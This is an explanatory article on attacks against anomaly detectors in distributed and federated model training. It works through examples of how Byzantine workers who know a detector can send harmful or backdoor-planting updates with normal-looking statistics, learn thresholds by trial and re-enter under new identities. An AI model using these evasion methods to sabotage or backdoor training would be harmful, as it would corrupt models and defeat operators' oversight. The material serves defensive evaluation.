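# Detector-aware attacks on anomaly detection in distributed training

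## How distributed training works and what its anomaly detectors measure

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer does part of the arithmetic and sends its results to others, which build on them without repeating the work. Large language models need this because no single processor has enough memory to hold them or enough speed to train them in a reasonable time. Meta, for example, used 16,384 graphics processors to train the largest version of Llama 3. Training depends on the results being right, but a machine that malfunctions, or whose owner wants the training to fail, can send wrong numbers that end up in the model.

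Anomaly detection is one defence against sabotage. A detector computes a few statistics of each message, compares them with the usual values for honest machines, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. This takes little computation and catches crude attacks. An attacker who knows which statistics the detector computes is harder to catch, because they can look for harmful messages that score as normal. How much damage they can do depends on what the machines exchange and what the detector measures.

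### One step under data parallelism

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training data. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, so training moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. Under data parallelism, each worker (a machine that computes part of a training run and sends its results to others) holds a copy of the whole model and computes a gradient on its own share of the data. The system then averages the gradients.

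Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the classic version, in which a central machine called a parameter server coordinates n workers. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Worker i computes a gradient estimate Vᵢ from a random sample of data and sends it back. The server combines the n estimates with a function F, usually the average, and updates the parameters:

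xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here γ is a small step size. Suppose five workers send gradient values of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 for one parameter. The average is 2, so with γ = 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.2. Many clusters have no server, and the workers sum their gradients among themselves using an operation called all-reduce, which gives the same result.

Workers connected by slow links communicate less often. In the 72-billion-parameter run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe in *Covenant-72B* (2026), each participant trained alone for 30 steps, computed the total change in its parameters (a "pseudo-gradient"), and sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at two bits each. A detector in such a system receives only this compressed summary, not the individual steps.

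### One step under pipeline parallelism

Data parallelism requires every worker to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism removes that requirement by dividing the model's layers into consecutive stages and putting each stage on a different worker. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes one training step in a system with seven stages. A coordinating process, the trainer, sends a small batch of text to a worker in the first stage. That worker runs its layers and returns their outputs, called activations. The trainer passes these to a worker in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel the same route in reverse. Each stage receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its own output, computes the gradient with respect to its input, and passes that back to the previous stage. These backward messages are called activation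 gradients. The gradients for a stage's own parameters stay on the worker that computed them.

In other pipelines, the workers pass activations directly to each other, but the messages have the same content. Most real systems combine the two forms of parallelism. In Agora, several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches. They average their parameters every 20 steps to keep the copies from diverging.

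A wrong message does a different kind of damage here, because it can make an honest worker compute a harmful update. Consider a model with two stages and one parameter in each. The first stage multiplies its input by 3, the second multiplies by 0.5, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target of 4. For an input of 2, the first stage sends the activation 6, the output is 3, and the second stage computes a gradient of −6 for its own parameter, so it raises the parameter. If the first stage sends −6 instead, the output is −3 and the second stage computes a gradient of +42. The second stage's worker has calculated correctly, but it will now lower its parameter instead of raising it, and the change will be seven times as large.

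### What the receiver cannot see

Each of these messages is a list of numbers, with no record of how they were calculated. To check one directly, a receiver would have to repeat the calculation using the sender's data and parameters. Blanchard and colleagues considered having every machine recompute every update and concluded that the extra computation would defeat the purpose of distributing the work. If the machines instead agree on an update that one of them proposes, they have "no way to check" that it came from a correct calculation on real data. Checking is even harder with pipeline parallelism. A worker in Agora holds only its own stage, and the trainer, which sees all the traffic, holds no parameters, so neither could redo another stage's work.

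This matters less when one organisation owns all the machines, as is often the case in conventional distributed training (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*). Inside a data centre, or across several that belong to one company, the usual cause of trouble is broken hardware. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faults in processors or memory. Security becomes the problem when the machines belong to different parties or an intruder takes over some of them.

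Federated learning is the oldest such setting. Hospitals, companies or personal devices each train a copy of a model on data they keep private and send only the resulting model changes to a server, which merges them into a new global model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) lists healthcare and finance among the fields that use it. The server cannot repeat a client's work because, by design, it never sees the client's data.

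Training over the internet by volunteers or paid strangers is newer. Early runs admitted only approved participants. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, ran on at most 14 machines with 112 processors in total, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, also kept a list of approved participants. Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable hardware join and rewarded them through a blockchain. Pluralis-8B, the run that Avraham and colleagues report, used pipeline parallelism to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. The run recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), which describes a design for pipeline training by paid strangers, says that one of the basic limits of earlier distributed training is that malicious participants can disrupt it when there are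 no effective incentives. Payment also gives participants a motive to cheat by submitting numbers that only look like work. Covenant-72B therefore gives a negative score to any participant whose update improves the model more on random data than on the data assigned to that participant, which helps to catch those who copy someone else's update.

### Byzantine workers

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The word comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computer systems. The definition is deliberately pessimistic. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that Byzantine workers may know the whole system and its learning algorithm, and may collude. Blanchard and colleagues also let them see what the honest workers send.

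Plain averaging fails against even one Byzantine worker. In the example with five workers, suppose the first four send 1, 2, 2 and 3 as before, and the fifth sends −58 to make the average −10. The parameter now rises by 1.0 instead of falling by 0.2. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one Byzantine worker can make any weighted sum of the messages equal any vector it chooses, as long as no weight is zero. A value of −58 is easy to spot among small positive numbers, but Yin and colleagues warn that Byzantine machines that send only moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant harm.

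Nearly every defence assumes that Byzantine workers are a minority (f < n/2, where f of the n workers are Byzantine), because these defences compare workers with each other. If attackers make up more than half, the typical message is theirs and the honest messages are the outliers. In a pipeline, the assumption has to hold within every stage. With 16 stages of eight workers each, four attackers in the same stage are enough to remove its honest majority, though they are only 3% of the 128 workers. One party can also break the assumption by registering many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Dang and colleagues list Sybil attacks among the threats to distributed learning, and a run that anyone may join needs a way to make extra identities hard to obtain.

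### The parts of a detector

A detector has four parts: a statistic, a reference, a threshold, and a response. The statistic is a number, or a short list of numbers, computed from a message. The detector compares the statistic with the reference. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the detector applies the response to the sender.

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), a detector for federated learning, reduces each client's update to a "fingerprint" of summary statistics, including its length, the share of that length in each layer, the mean, variance and skewness of its entries, and the fraction of entries near zero. It then measures each fingerprint's distance from the median fingerprint of all clients in that round. It flags clients whose distance exceeds the median distance by more than λ times the median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a value and the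 median), with λ usually between 2 and 3, and leaves them out of that round's average.

For example, suppose seven clients have fingerprints that consist only of length, with values 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 30. The median is 11, so the distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 19. The median and the median absolute deviation of these distances are both 1. With λ = 3, the detector flags any distance above 1 + 3 × 1 = 4. It flags the client at 30 and would pass any length from 7 to 15.

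In other detectors, the reference can be a running average of past messages, as in SENTINEL, a detector for pipeline parallelism by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), or a gradient that the server computes on a small trusted dataset. The response can be exclusion from one round, a lower weight, lost pay or a permanent ban. Every reference carries some risk for honest workers with unusual data, because their messages may be far from everyone else's.

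Four statistics recur throughout the literature. The message g and the reference m each have d entries, written gⱼ and mⱼ.

- The norm, or length: ‖g‖ = √(Σⱼ gⱼ²).
- The distance from the reference, often a mean: ‖g − m‖.
- The cosine similarity: (Σⱼ gⱼmⱼ) / (‖g‖ · ‖m‖). It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposed.
- The sign-flip share: the number of entries where gⱼ and mⱼ differ in sign, divided by d.

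With the reference m = (2, 2, −2, 2), whose norm is 4, four possible messages come out as follows.

| Message | Norm | Distance | Cosine | Sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −1, 2), an ordinary honest message | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 0% |
| (20, 20, −20, 20), the reference times ten | 40 | 36 | 1 | 0% |
| (−2, −2, 2, −2), the reference reversed | 4 | 8 | −1 | 100% |
| (2, 2, 2, 2), one entry reversed | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 25% |

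The norm alone misses the reversed message, which would undo the training. The cosine and the sign-flip share miss the message that is ten times too long. Designers therefore tend to combine several statistics and flag a worker if any one of them passes its threshold. Adding more statistics does not necessarily fix the problem, though. If an attacker reverses every sign in an update, only the mean and the skewness change among the TinyGuard statistics listed above.

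### Detection and robust aggregation

Robust aggregation combines the workers' gradients by a rule that limits how far outliers can pull the result. Unlike detection, it doesn't identify the workers responsible. Three such rules come up often.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the workers' values for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, scores each worker's vector by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the vector with the lowest score as the update. Its guarantee holds only if 2f + 2 < n, so at most three of ten workers can be Byzantine.

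The median of 1, 2, 2, 3 and −58 is 2. The trimmed mean, with one value cut from each end, is about 1.67. Krum with f = 1 picks one of the 2s. All three results are close to the honest average of 2, and the attacker's influence has shrunk from 12 units to a third of a unit or less. But the attacker still takes part in every later round. A detector can remove the attacker permanently, though it sometimes removes an honest worker.

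Real systems combine detection with robust aggregation. In Covenant-72B, a validator measures how much each sampled update lowers the loss on a small batch of data and combines this with quick checks on every participant to choose whose updates to include. The system then rescales the chosen updates relative to their median norm, so that no participant can dominate through the size of its update alone. In a pipeline, robust aggregation can protect the averaging among copies of the same stage, but not the activations passed between stages. Activations from different batches don't estimate a common quantity, and each goes straight to the next stage, so there is no median to take. Pipelines therefore depend more on detection.

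### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a run has 100 workers, ten of them malicious, and a detector flags twelve workers by the end.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious workers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest workers | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged workers that are malicious, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of malicious workers that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest workers that the detector flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4%. A detector can have a low false positive rate but mediocre precision, as in this table, when honest workers far outnumber malicious ones.

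The "case" in that last definition may be a message, a training step, a worker or a whole run, and the rates for these are not interchangeable. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest messages, an honest worker that sends 10,000 will set off about ten alarms, and an operator who bans workers at the first alarm will eventually ban almost everyone.

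## What it means for an attacker to know the detector

A detector-aware attacker uses knowledge of the detector to choose which messages to send. The harm they can do depends on which parts of the detector they know, how many workers they control and what they want to happen to the model. Published tests make very different assumptions about all three, so their results are hard to compare.

### Knowledge, control and goals

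An attacker may know the detection statistics, the reference, the current thresholds, the honest workers' messages, or any combination of these. The earlier example of seven clients, whose detector compares only the lengths of their updates, shows how this knowledge helps. Six honest clients send updates of lengths 9, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, and the attacker sends one of length 30, which the detector flags. An attacker who knows only that the detector measures length will send a shorter update, but has to guess how short. If they also know the formula for the threshold, they can estimate the limit from the length of their own honest update. If they know the other six lengths too, they can calculate that 15 passes and 16 does not.

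Controlling more workers also helps the attacker. If the attacker takes over the client that sent 9 and one of those that sent 10, the remaining honest lengths are 10, 11, 11 and 12. If all three malicious clients now send 20, the median rises to 12, the allowed distance from it rises from 4 to 8, and all three pass. They are still a minority, but each can send an update a third longer than a lone attacker could. Assumptions about coordination therefore matter, and they vary even within a paper. Dolatabadi and colleagues first assume that malicious workers cannot collude, then relax this assumption later.

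An attacker's control also depends on how much of each worker it can change. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a detector for federated learning, assumes an attacker who controls up to half of the clients. This attacker can alter those clients' data, training code and settings, rewrite their updates before sending them, and choose when to attack.

Some attackers want the finished model to perform badly, some want training to stall, and others want to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Its ordinary accuracy can stay the same, so an operator who watches the loss may notice nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 backdoor attacks and found that most took hold within about 30 rounds and lasted for more than 200.

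### One word for several attackers

Researchers usually call an attack "adaptive" if the attacker has adjusted it to a defence, but that defence is not always the one under test. Zhang and colleagues use the word in both senses. In their main experiments, the adaptive attacks are mostly published ones that target older defences such as Krum and the median. In later tests, the attacker knows FLTracer, the defence under test, and tries to evade its checks.

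Work on images adds more variants. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for training images that an attacker has poisoned to create a backdoor. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) and *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) each describe a detector for adversarial examples, which are images altered enough to make a classifier mislabel them but so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

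| Test | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main experiments | Mostly how older defences work | Several cooperating clients | Lower accuracy or a backdoor |
| Zhang and colleagues, later tests | FLTracer's checks and, in some tests, every honest update | Malicious clients' updates and timing | Lower accuracy or a backdoor |
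| Pan and colleagues, "white-box" | The full procedure, the network designs and the data | Poisoned training images | A backdoor |
| Pan and colleagues, "gray-box" | The procedure and the data, but not the network designs | Poisoned training images | A backdoor |
| Karkar and colleagues, first attack | Whether the detector flagged each image | One image at a time | Any wrong label |
| Karkar and colleagues, second attack | The detection statistics | One image at a time | Any wrong label |
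| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | The complete scoring rule | One image at a time, within a limit on the change | A particular wrong label |

A detector can do well in an "adaptive" test of the kind in the first row without facing an attacker who uses any knowledge of how it works.

### Subtle attacks, informed attacks and faults

An attack can be subtle without being detector-aware. Dolatabadi and colleagues define seven attacks for testing SENTINEL, their detector for pipeline parallelism. The subtlest, "invisible noise", replaces a message with random values based on the honest message's mean and spread. It uses none of SENTINEL's statistics or thresholds, so the attack would be the same if SENTINEL measured something else. Such an attack may still evade detection, but if it is caught, that is little evidence of what an attacker could achieve by looking for the detector's weak points.

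An attacker can also know a great deal without using it to hide. In the plain averaging example, the Byzantine worker that wanted an average of −10 had to know that the other four gradients summed to 8 before it could work out that it should send −58. Knowing the sum let it produce exactly the average it wanted, but its message was still easy to spot.

Hardware faults differ from both because nobody chooses the errors. A detector that misses one random error in a thousand would miss about one in a thousand hardware faults, but an attacker could work out which errors it misses and send only those. A good record against faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch sabotage.

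### From mimicry to direct attacks on detectors

Computer security researchers ran into this problem before machine learning researchers did. An intrusion detector can watch a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. In a well-known design by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues, the detector records every sequence of six consecutive calls during normal operation, and later counts the sequences that are missing from this record. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the term mimicry for doing damage through behaviour that such a detector accepts as normal, and showed that it could hide a known attack from one published detector. They also pointed out that popularity makes a detector less effective, because attackers learn to evade whatever many sites install.

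Statistic matching applies the same idea to training messages. The intrusion detector compares sequences of calls with its record, and a gradient detector compares a norm or a cosine with the range for honest messages. In both cases the attacker looks for something harmful that the detector accepts.

The problem returned with adversarial examples. David Wagner and Nicholas Carlini published a paper in 2017 on bypassing ten methods of detecting them, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues published one in 2020 on adaptive attacks against such defences. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite both for the lesson that a detector may work well against fixed attacks but still fail once the attacker's objective includes the detector's score. The attacker then searches for an image that gets both the wrong label and a normal score, instead of first finding one that gets the wrong label and hoping it passes the detector.

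### A detector trained against its own attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried to build a detector that withstands this kind of attack. Their system has two neural networks, a classifier that labels the image and a verifier that starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains separately. The detection statistic is 1 − p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. They set each label's threshold so that 95% of clean images with that label score below it, which gives a false positive rate of about 5%.

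The verifier trains on adversarial images made to defeat it, learning to give each one its true label. Each image fools both the classifier and the current verifier, and produces internal activations that resemble those of genuine images of the target class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call the activations typical of a class its "signature".

They tested the result on three public collections of small images, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. The attacker knew the whole scoring rule and could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For each test, they gathered 1,000 altered images that the classifier mislabelled as the attacker wanted, and measured the bypass rate, the share that the detector accepted. The bypass rate, averaged over three training runs, was 57.23% on CIFAR-10, 56.90% on SVHN and 51.30% on STL-10. They also attacked four standard detectors, targeting each one's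 own score, and these detectors accepted between 97% and 100% of the altered images.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, they removed them one at a time on CIFAR-10. Without adaptive training, the bypass rate rose from 53.80% to 99.80%, and the AUC fell from 81.66% to 0.98%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 50%. An AUC of 0.98% means that the detector gave the adversarial image the lower score almost every time, which no choice of threshold can fix. Removing the signatures slightly improved detection, but they mainly helped the verifier classify clean images accurately.

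This is good evidence that training against direct attacks helps, but that an informed attacker still gets past the detector about half the time. The protection was also narrow. When the limit was on the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the bypass rate was 95.63% on CIFAR-10 and 94.53% on SVHN, but only 37.60% on STL-10.

None of these experiments involved training messages, so the comparison is imperfect. An image attacker has to keep the change small, while a Byzantine worker can send any numbers that the detector accepts. But the image attacker needs only one mislabelled image to succeed, whereas a worker who wants to ruin a model usually has to pass the detector at many steps. The experiments don't show which difference matters more.

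### Would a real attacker know?

Operators don't have to tell attackers how their detectors work. Pan and colleagues consider full disclosure rare in practice, and their results show that secrecy can help a great deal. They tested a white-box attacker, who knew the designs of the neural networks inside the detector, and a gray-box attacker, who knew the procedure and the data but guessed the designs incorrectly. Against BadNets, a common backdoor attack, the detector found 60.6% of the white-box attacker's poisoned images and 99.7% of the gray-box attacker's. For Narcissus, another backdoor attack, the figures were 36.0% and 100%. Secrecy made almost no difference for a third attack, which blends the trigger into the image, because the detector found over 98% of the poisoned images in both cases.

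Some secrets protect a detector less than others. In the example with seven clients, the detector flags a message if its length differs from the median of 11 by more than 1 + λ × 1. This allows a length of 15 if λ is 3 and 14 if λ is 2, so an attacker who doesn't know which value the operator chose can send 14 and pass in either case. There is often little to keep secret about a detector for training messages besides a few numbers like λ, because its statistics are simple formulas and not the outputs of a private network.

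Secrets are also hard to keep. Wagner and Soto argued that once many sites install a detector, its source code will leak, and that an attacker can approximate its record of normal behaviour by looking at similar machines. Both arguments apply to distributed training. The code of all four detectors in the table above is public. As for the reference, every worker can do its own task honestly and see what a normal message looks like. Under data parallelism with plain averaging, it can even calculate the average of everyone's gradients from two successive versions of the model:

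F = (xₜ − xₜ₊₁) / γ

In the earlier example, the parameter fell by 0.2 with a step size of 0.1, so the average gradient was 2. A worker in a pipeline doesn't receive the messages of other workers in its stage, but it holds the same or nearly the same parameters, so its own correct activations are a fair sample of theirs.

Repeated participation lets attackers learn the rest by trial. This is difficult to prevent because honest workers sometimes send odd messages and need some leniency. SENTINEL bans a worker immediately for a deviation 100 times above the threshold, but otherwise only after five violations, and it cancels one violation after 100 consecutive clean steps. A malicious worker can therefore trigger four mild alarms without being banned, and more if it behaves well in between. After flagging a message, SENTINEL sends back a stored average gradient so that the worker notices no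 change, but a ban is harder to hide. A banned attacker may also be able to return under a new identity, which would not stand out in a run with hundreds of arrivals and departures, such as Pluralis-8B.

The image experiments by Karkar and colleagues give some idea of what an attacker can achieve by trial and error alone. An attacker who learned only whether the detector had flagged each image turned 6.8% of the detected adversarial images into undetected ones. An attacker who knew the detection statistics did so for 14%. Both rates are low, and detection never fell below 85%, but this may partly reflect weak attacks. The detector uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose output changes in jumps, so an attacker who improves images in small steps gets little guidance from it.

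### Randomised checks

Random decisions can stay secret even if everything else about the detector is public, since the defender makes them only after the message arrives. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, analyse this as a game. The attacker knows the probability that the defender will inspect each possible action, but not the outcome of any particular draw. If R is what an action is worth to the attacker when it goes undetected, and the defender inspects it with probability c, the attacker expects to gain (1 − c) · R. In the simplest version, where the defender observes the action itself, the best policy is

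c = max(1 − V/R, 0)

where V is the lowest cap on the attacker's expected gain that the defender can afford without exceeding the permitted false positive rate. Suppose V is 50. The defender inspects an action worth 100 half the time and one worth 200 three-quarters of the time, so the attacker expects 50 from either. The defender never inspects an action worth 40, because doing so would use up false positives to prevent a gain already below the cap.

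Petrova and colleagues tested a more general version on 20,000 real internet queries, with an attacker who smuggles data out of a network inside such queries. At a permitted false positive rate of 5%, the attacker's best expected gain was 58.75 against their detector and between 85.83 and 131.00 against four standard detectors. The difference isn't due only to randomness, because their detector also took the attacker's goals into account and the others did not.

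Random checks in distributed training work better against an attacker who has to act repeatedly. If an attack needs ten harmful messages and each has an even chance of inspection, all ten get through about once in a thousand attempts. But harms too small to reach the inspection level still pass every time, and a fast attack may be over before a check happens. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling as a way to verify work because they found that some attacks can damage training within a few iterations.

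An operator loses nothing by keeping thresholds private, and fresh randomness is worth having. But when estimating undetected harm, it is safer to assume that the attacker knows the code, the statistics, the thresholds and a good approximation of the reference, and lacks only the random draws. A test with a less informed attacker is still useful for measuring how much protection secrecy adds, as long as it is reported alongside the harder test.

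### What an evaluation has to do

An evaluation is detector-aware only if it attacks the detector being evaluated through that detector's own rule. The attacker should also try hard to succeed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far warn that a detector can look robust merely because the attacker's optimisation failed, and they recommend reporting how often the attacks achieve their aim. The evaluation should also include different kinds of attack. Their three attacks with a per-pixel limit gave nearly identical bypass rates on CIFAR-10, all around 57%, and only an attack with a different limit exposed the weakness.

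The test also has to measure harm and detection together. An attacker can always avoid alarms by behaving honestly, so a low detection rate means little unless the messages do damage. The relevant result is how much worse the model becomes while the detector raises no alarm or, if the detector tolerates a few violations, while the worker avoids a ban. The test should fix the false positive rate beforehand and state whether it is per message, step, worker or run. It should also last long enough for malicious workers to learn from the detector's responses, and let them coordinate.

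Finally, the attacker has to satisfy all the statistics jointly. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on FLTracer's checks one by one and then in combination. An attacker who left three of its statistics unchanged reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.09%. One who evaded the check on training tasks planted a backdoor that worked on 27.09% of the images containing the trigger. An attack designed to evade several checks together planted one that worked on 10.31%. Zhang and colleagues plausibly conclude that each extra check restricts the attacker further. But if both backdoor attacks faced the complete system, as their description suggests, an attacker who knew every check could have used the one that reached 27.09%. The combined attack was then not the best available, which shows that a failed joint attack gives only a lower limit on what an informed attacker could do.

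Testing each statistic separately can make a detector look safer than it is. An attacker who considers only the norm might send the reversed reference from the earlier table of messages, and one who considers only the cosine might send the reference times ten. A detector that checks both statistics catches both attackers, but some other harmful message might still pass both checks.

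## How harmful messages can have normal statistics

Harmful messages with normal statistics almost always exist, because a detector reduces each message to a few numbers. The gradient of a model with a million parameters has a million entries, and a detector might compute ten statistics from it. Many different gradients give the same ten values, so the detector cannot distinguish them. Whether any of them is harmful depends on what the statistics measure.

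### Many messages behind the same numbers

The earlier table of messages used the reference m = (2, 2, −2, 2) and an ordinary honest message, (3, 2, −1, 2). The message (1, 2, −3, 2) has the same norm (4.2), distance from the reference (1.4), cosine (0.94) and share of sign flips (zero) as the honest one, so no threshold on these four statistics can separate them. Yet they differ from the reference in opposite directions, since the honest message is higher by 1 in the first and third entries and the other is lower by 1 in both.

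The four statistics also overlap. The norm and the cosine already determine the distance, by the law of cosines:

‖g − m‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖m‖² − 2 · ‖g‖ · ‖m‖ · cos(g, m)

For the honest message, this gives 18 + 16 − 32 = 2, whose square root is about 1.4, the value in the table. Measuring all three therefore gives a detector only two independent facts about the message.

Fixing the value of one statistic generally puts one equation on the d entries of a message, so fixing k statistics usually leaves d − k independent directions in which the message can change slightly without changing any of them. If d is 1,000,000 and k is 10, there are 999,990 such directions. Real detectors allow even more changes because they accept a range of values for each statistic.

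Most of those directions are harmless, at least in the short run. If one of n workers changes its gradient by v, and the system averages the gradients, the loss after a small step changes by about

−(γ/n) · (∇L · v)

where ∇L is the true gradient of the loss and ∇L · v is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A change at right angles to the true gradient has an inner product of zero, so it has almost no immediate effect on the loss. One accurate measurement of this product would protect the loss better than thousands of unrelated statistics. But the true gradient is what the workers are trying to estimate in the first place, so the detector has only an approximation of it. An attacker who wants a backdoor also needs a different direction, which depends on a trigger the operator doesn't know. Counting dimensions therefore doesn't prove that a detector will fail, but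 it does show that the choice of statistics matters much more than their number.

### A shift hidden in the noise

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 parameters and 100 workers. Each entry of an honest gradient varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.01, independently of the other entries and the other workers, because each worker draws different data. An honest message then lies at a distance of about

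√(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10

from the mean. This distance hardly varies, because the large and small deviations even out over a million entries. Nearly all honest messages are within 0.02 of 10.

Now suppose that 20 of the workers are malicious and agree on a common shift of 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.003, in every entry, upwards in half of the entries and downwards in the other half. The shift has length √(1,000,000 × 0.003²) = 3. If the attackers also add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00954 instead of 0.01, the noise has length 9.54 and the total distance is √(3² + 9.54²) = 10, the same as for an honest worker. The individual entries also look ordinary, since about 0.26% of them are more than three of the honest workers' standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for an honest worker.

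The damage depends on the shift's direction. Suppose each entry of the mean gradient is either 0.002 or −0.002, giving the gradient a length of 2, and the shift opposes it in every entry. An entry with an honest mean of 0.002 then has a mean of −0.001 in the attackers' messages. When the system averages all 100 messages, the mean falls from 0.002 to 0.0014, and training makes about 30% less progress in that step. This slowdown is modest, but the attackers can repeat the shift, and its effect can accumulate over many rounds.

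These distances are from the true mean, which the detector doesn't have. If it uses the average of all 100 messages instead, the attackers' messages are slightly closer to it than the honest workers' messages, at about 9.8 compared with 10.0, because they have pulled the average towards themselves.

### Comparing workers with each other

The attackers in this example share a shift that the honest workers don't, so a detector can look for messages that resemble each other. It subtracts the mean from each message and computes the cosine between every pair, which I will call the pairwise correlation. For two honest workers, this is near zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.001. For two attackers, the shift contributes 3² = 9 to the inner product and each message has length 10, so the correlation is about 9/(10 × 10) = 0.09. That is ninety standard deviations from zero, so the detector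 exposes the attack.

The threshold needs some margin, because 100 workers form 4,950 pairs and a few pairs will be unusual by chance. With a threshold of 0.005, attackers who add independent noise can use a shift of length 10 × √0.005, or about 0.7, instead of 3.

An attack's success also depends on how the system uses the statistic. FoolsGold, a defence by Clement Fung and colleagues, lowers the weight of clients whose gradients are very similar, which is useful against attackers who send nearly identical messages. Zhang and Ye (2025), in *FedThief*, summarise its rule as a weight proportional to 1 minus a client's highest cosine similarity with any other client. Applied to the deviations in this example, where the attackers' correlation is 0.09, the rule would give each attacker a weight of about 0.91 and each honest worker a weight of nearly 1. The attackers' share of the average would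 fall only from 20% to just under 19%.

Pairwise correlation works so well here because the honest workers have nothing in common beyond the mean. Real workers often have more in common. Several hospitals may use the same scanner, or several volunteers may receive text in the same language. Suppose such a shared trait adds the same vector to the gradient of each honest worker in the group, while their total distance from the mean remains 10. Their gradients now correlate with each other, so the detector needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging them.

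| Length of the honest workers' shared trait | Correlation within their group | Threshold with a margin of 0.005 | Longest shift that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 3.1 |

In the last row the original attack passes again, since the attackers look like one more group with unusual data.

Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with FLTracer. Some honest models trained on very unusual data had the same anomalies as models with backdoors. They therefore compare each client with its own past as well as with other clients, assuming that an honest client's data changes slowly and a backdoor attack causes a sudden jump. This helps if the attacker behaves honestly at first. It gives less protection against a client that is malicious from the start, and it wrongly flags honest clients whose data changes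 suddenly.

The limits in the table also assume that the attackers draw their noise independently. Twenty messages of length 10, all at right angles to each other, have an average of length 10/√20, or about 2.2. This is true of honest messages too, but their average points in a random direction, whereas coordinated attackers might choose theirs. Lengths and pairwise angles are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. An attacker average of length 2.2 moves the average of all 100 workers by about 0.45, compared with 0.6 in the original attack. Checking pairwise correlation therefore forces attackers to coordinate more carefully, but they could still cause about three quarters of the original shift.

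### The square root of the dimension

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) identified another weakness of distance: a small error in every entry can produce the same distance as a huge error in one. In the example, an honest message is 10 away from the mean because a million entries are each off by about 0.01. A message that is off by 10 in one entry and matches the mean in all the others is also 10 away. That single error is 1,000 times the standard deviation of an honest entry, a factor equal to the square root of d.

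The same gap appears in Krum, the rule that picks the message closest to its neighbours. Two honest messages have a squared distance of about 200, because both contain noise. If a malicious message has no noise and an error of a in one entry, its squared distance from an honest message is about 100 + a². It compares well with the honest messages as long as

100 + a² ≤ 200, or a ≤ 10 = √d · σ

where σ is the honest standard deviation of one entry. For a model with 100 million parameters, the same calculation allows an error of 10,000 standard deviations.

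El Mhamdi and colleagues show that Krum's proof of convergence doesn't guarantee a useful model. Convergence means that the parameters settle where the gradient is small. A large neural network has many such points, and an attacker with this much room can steer the parameters to one where the model is useless.

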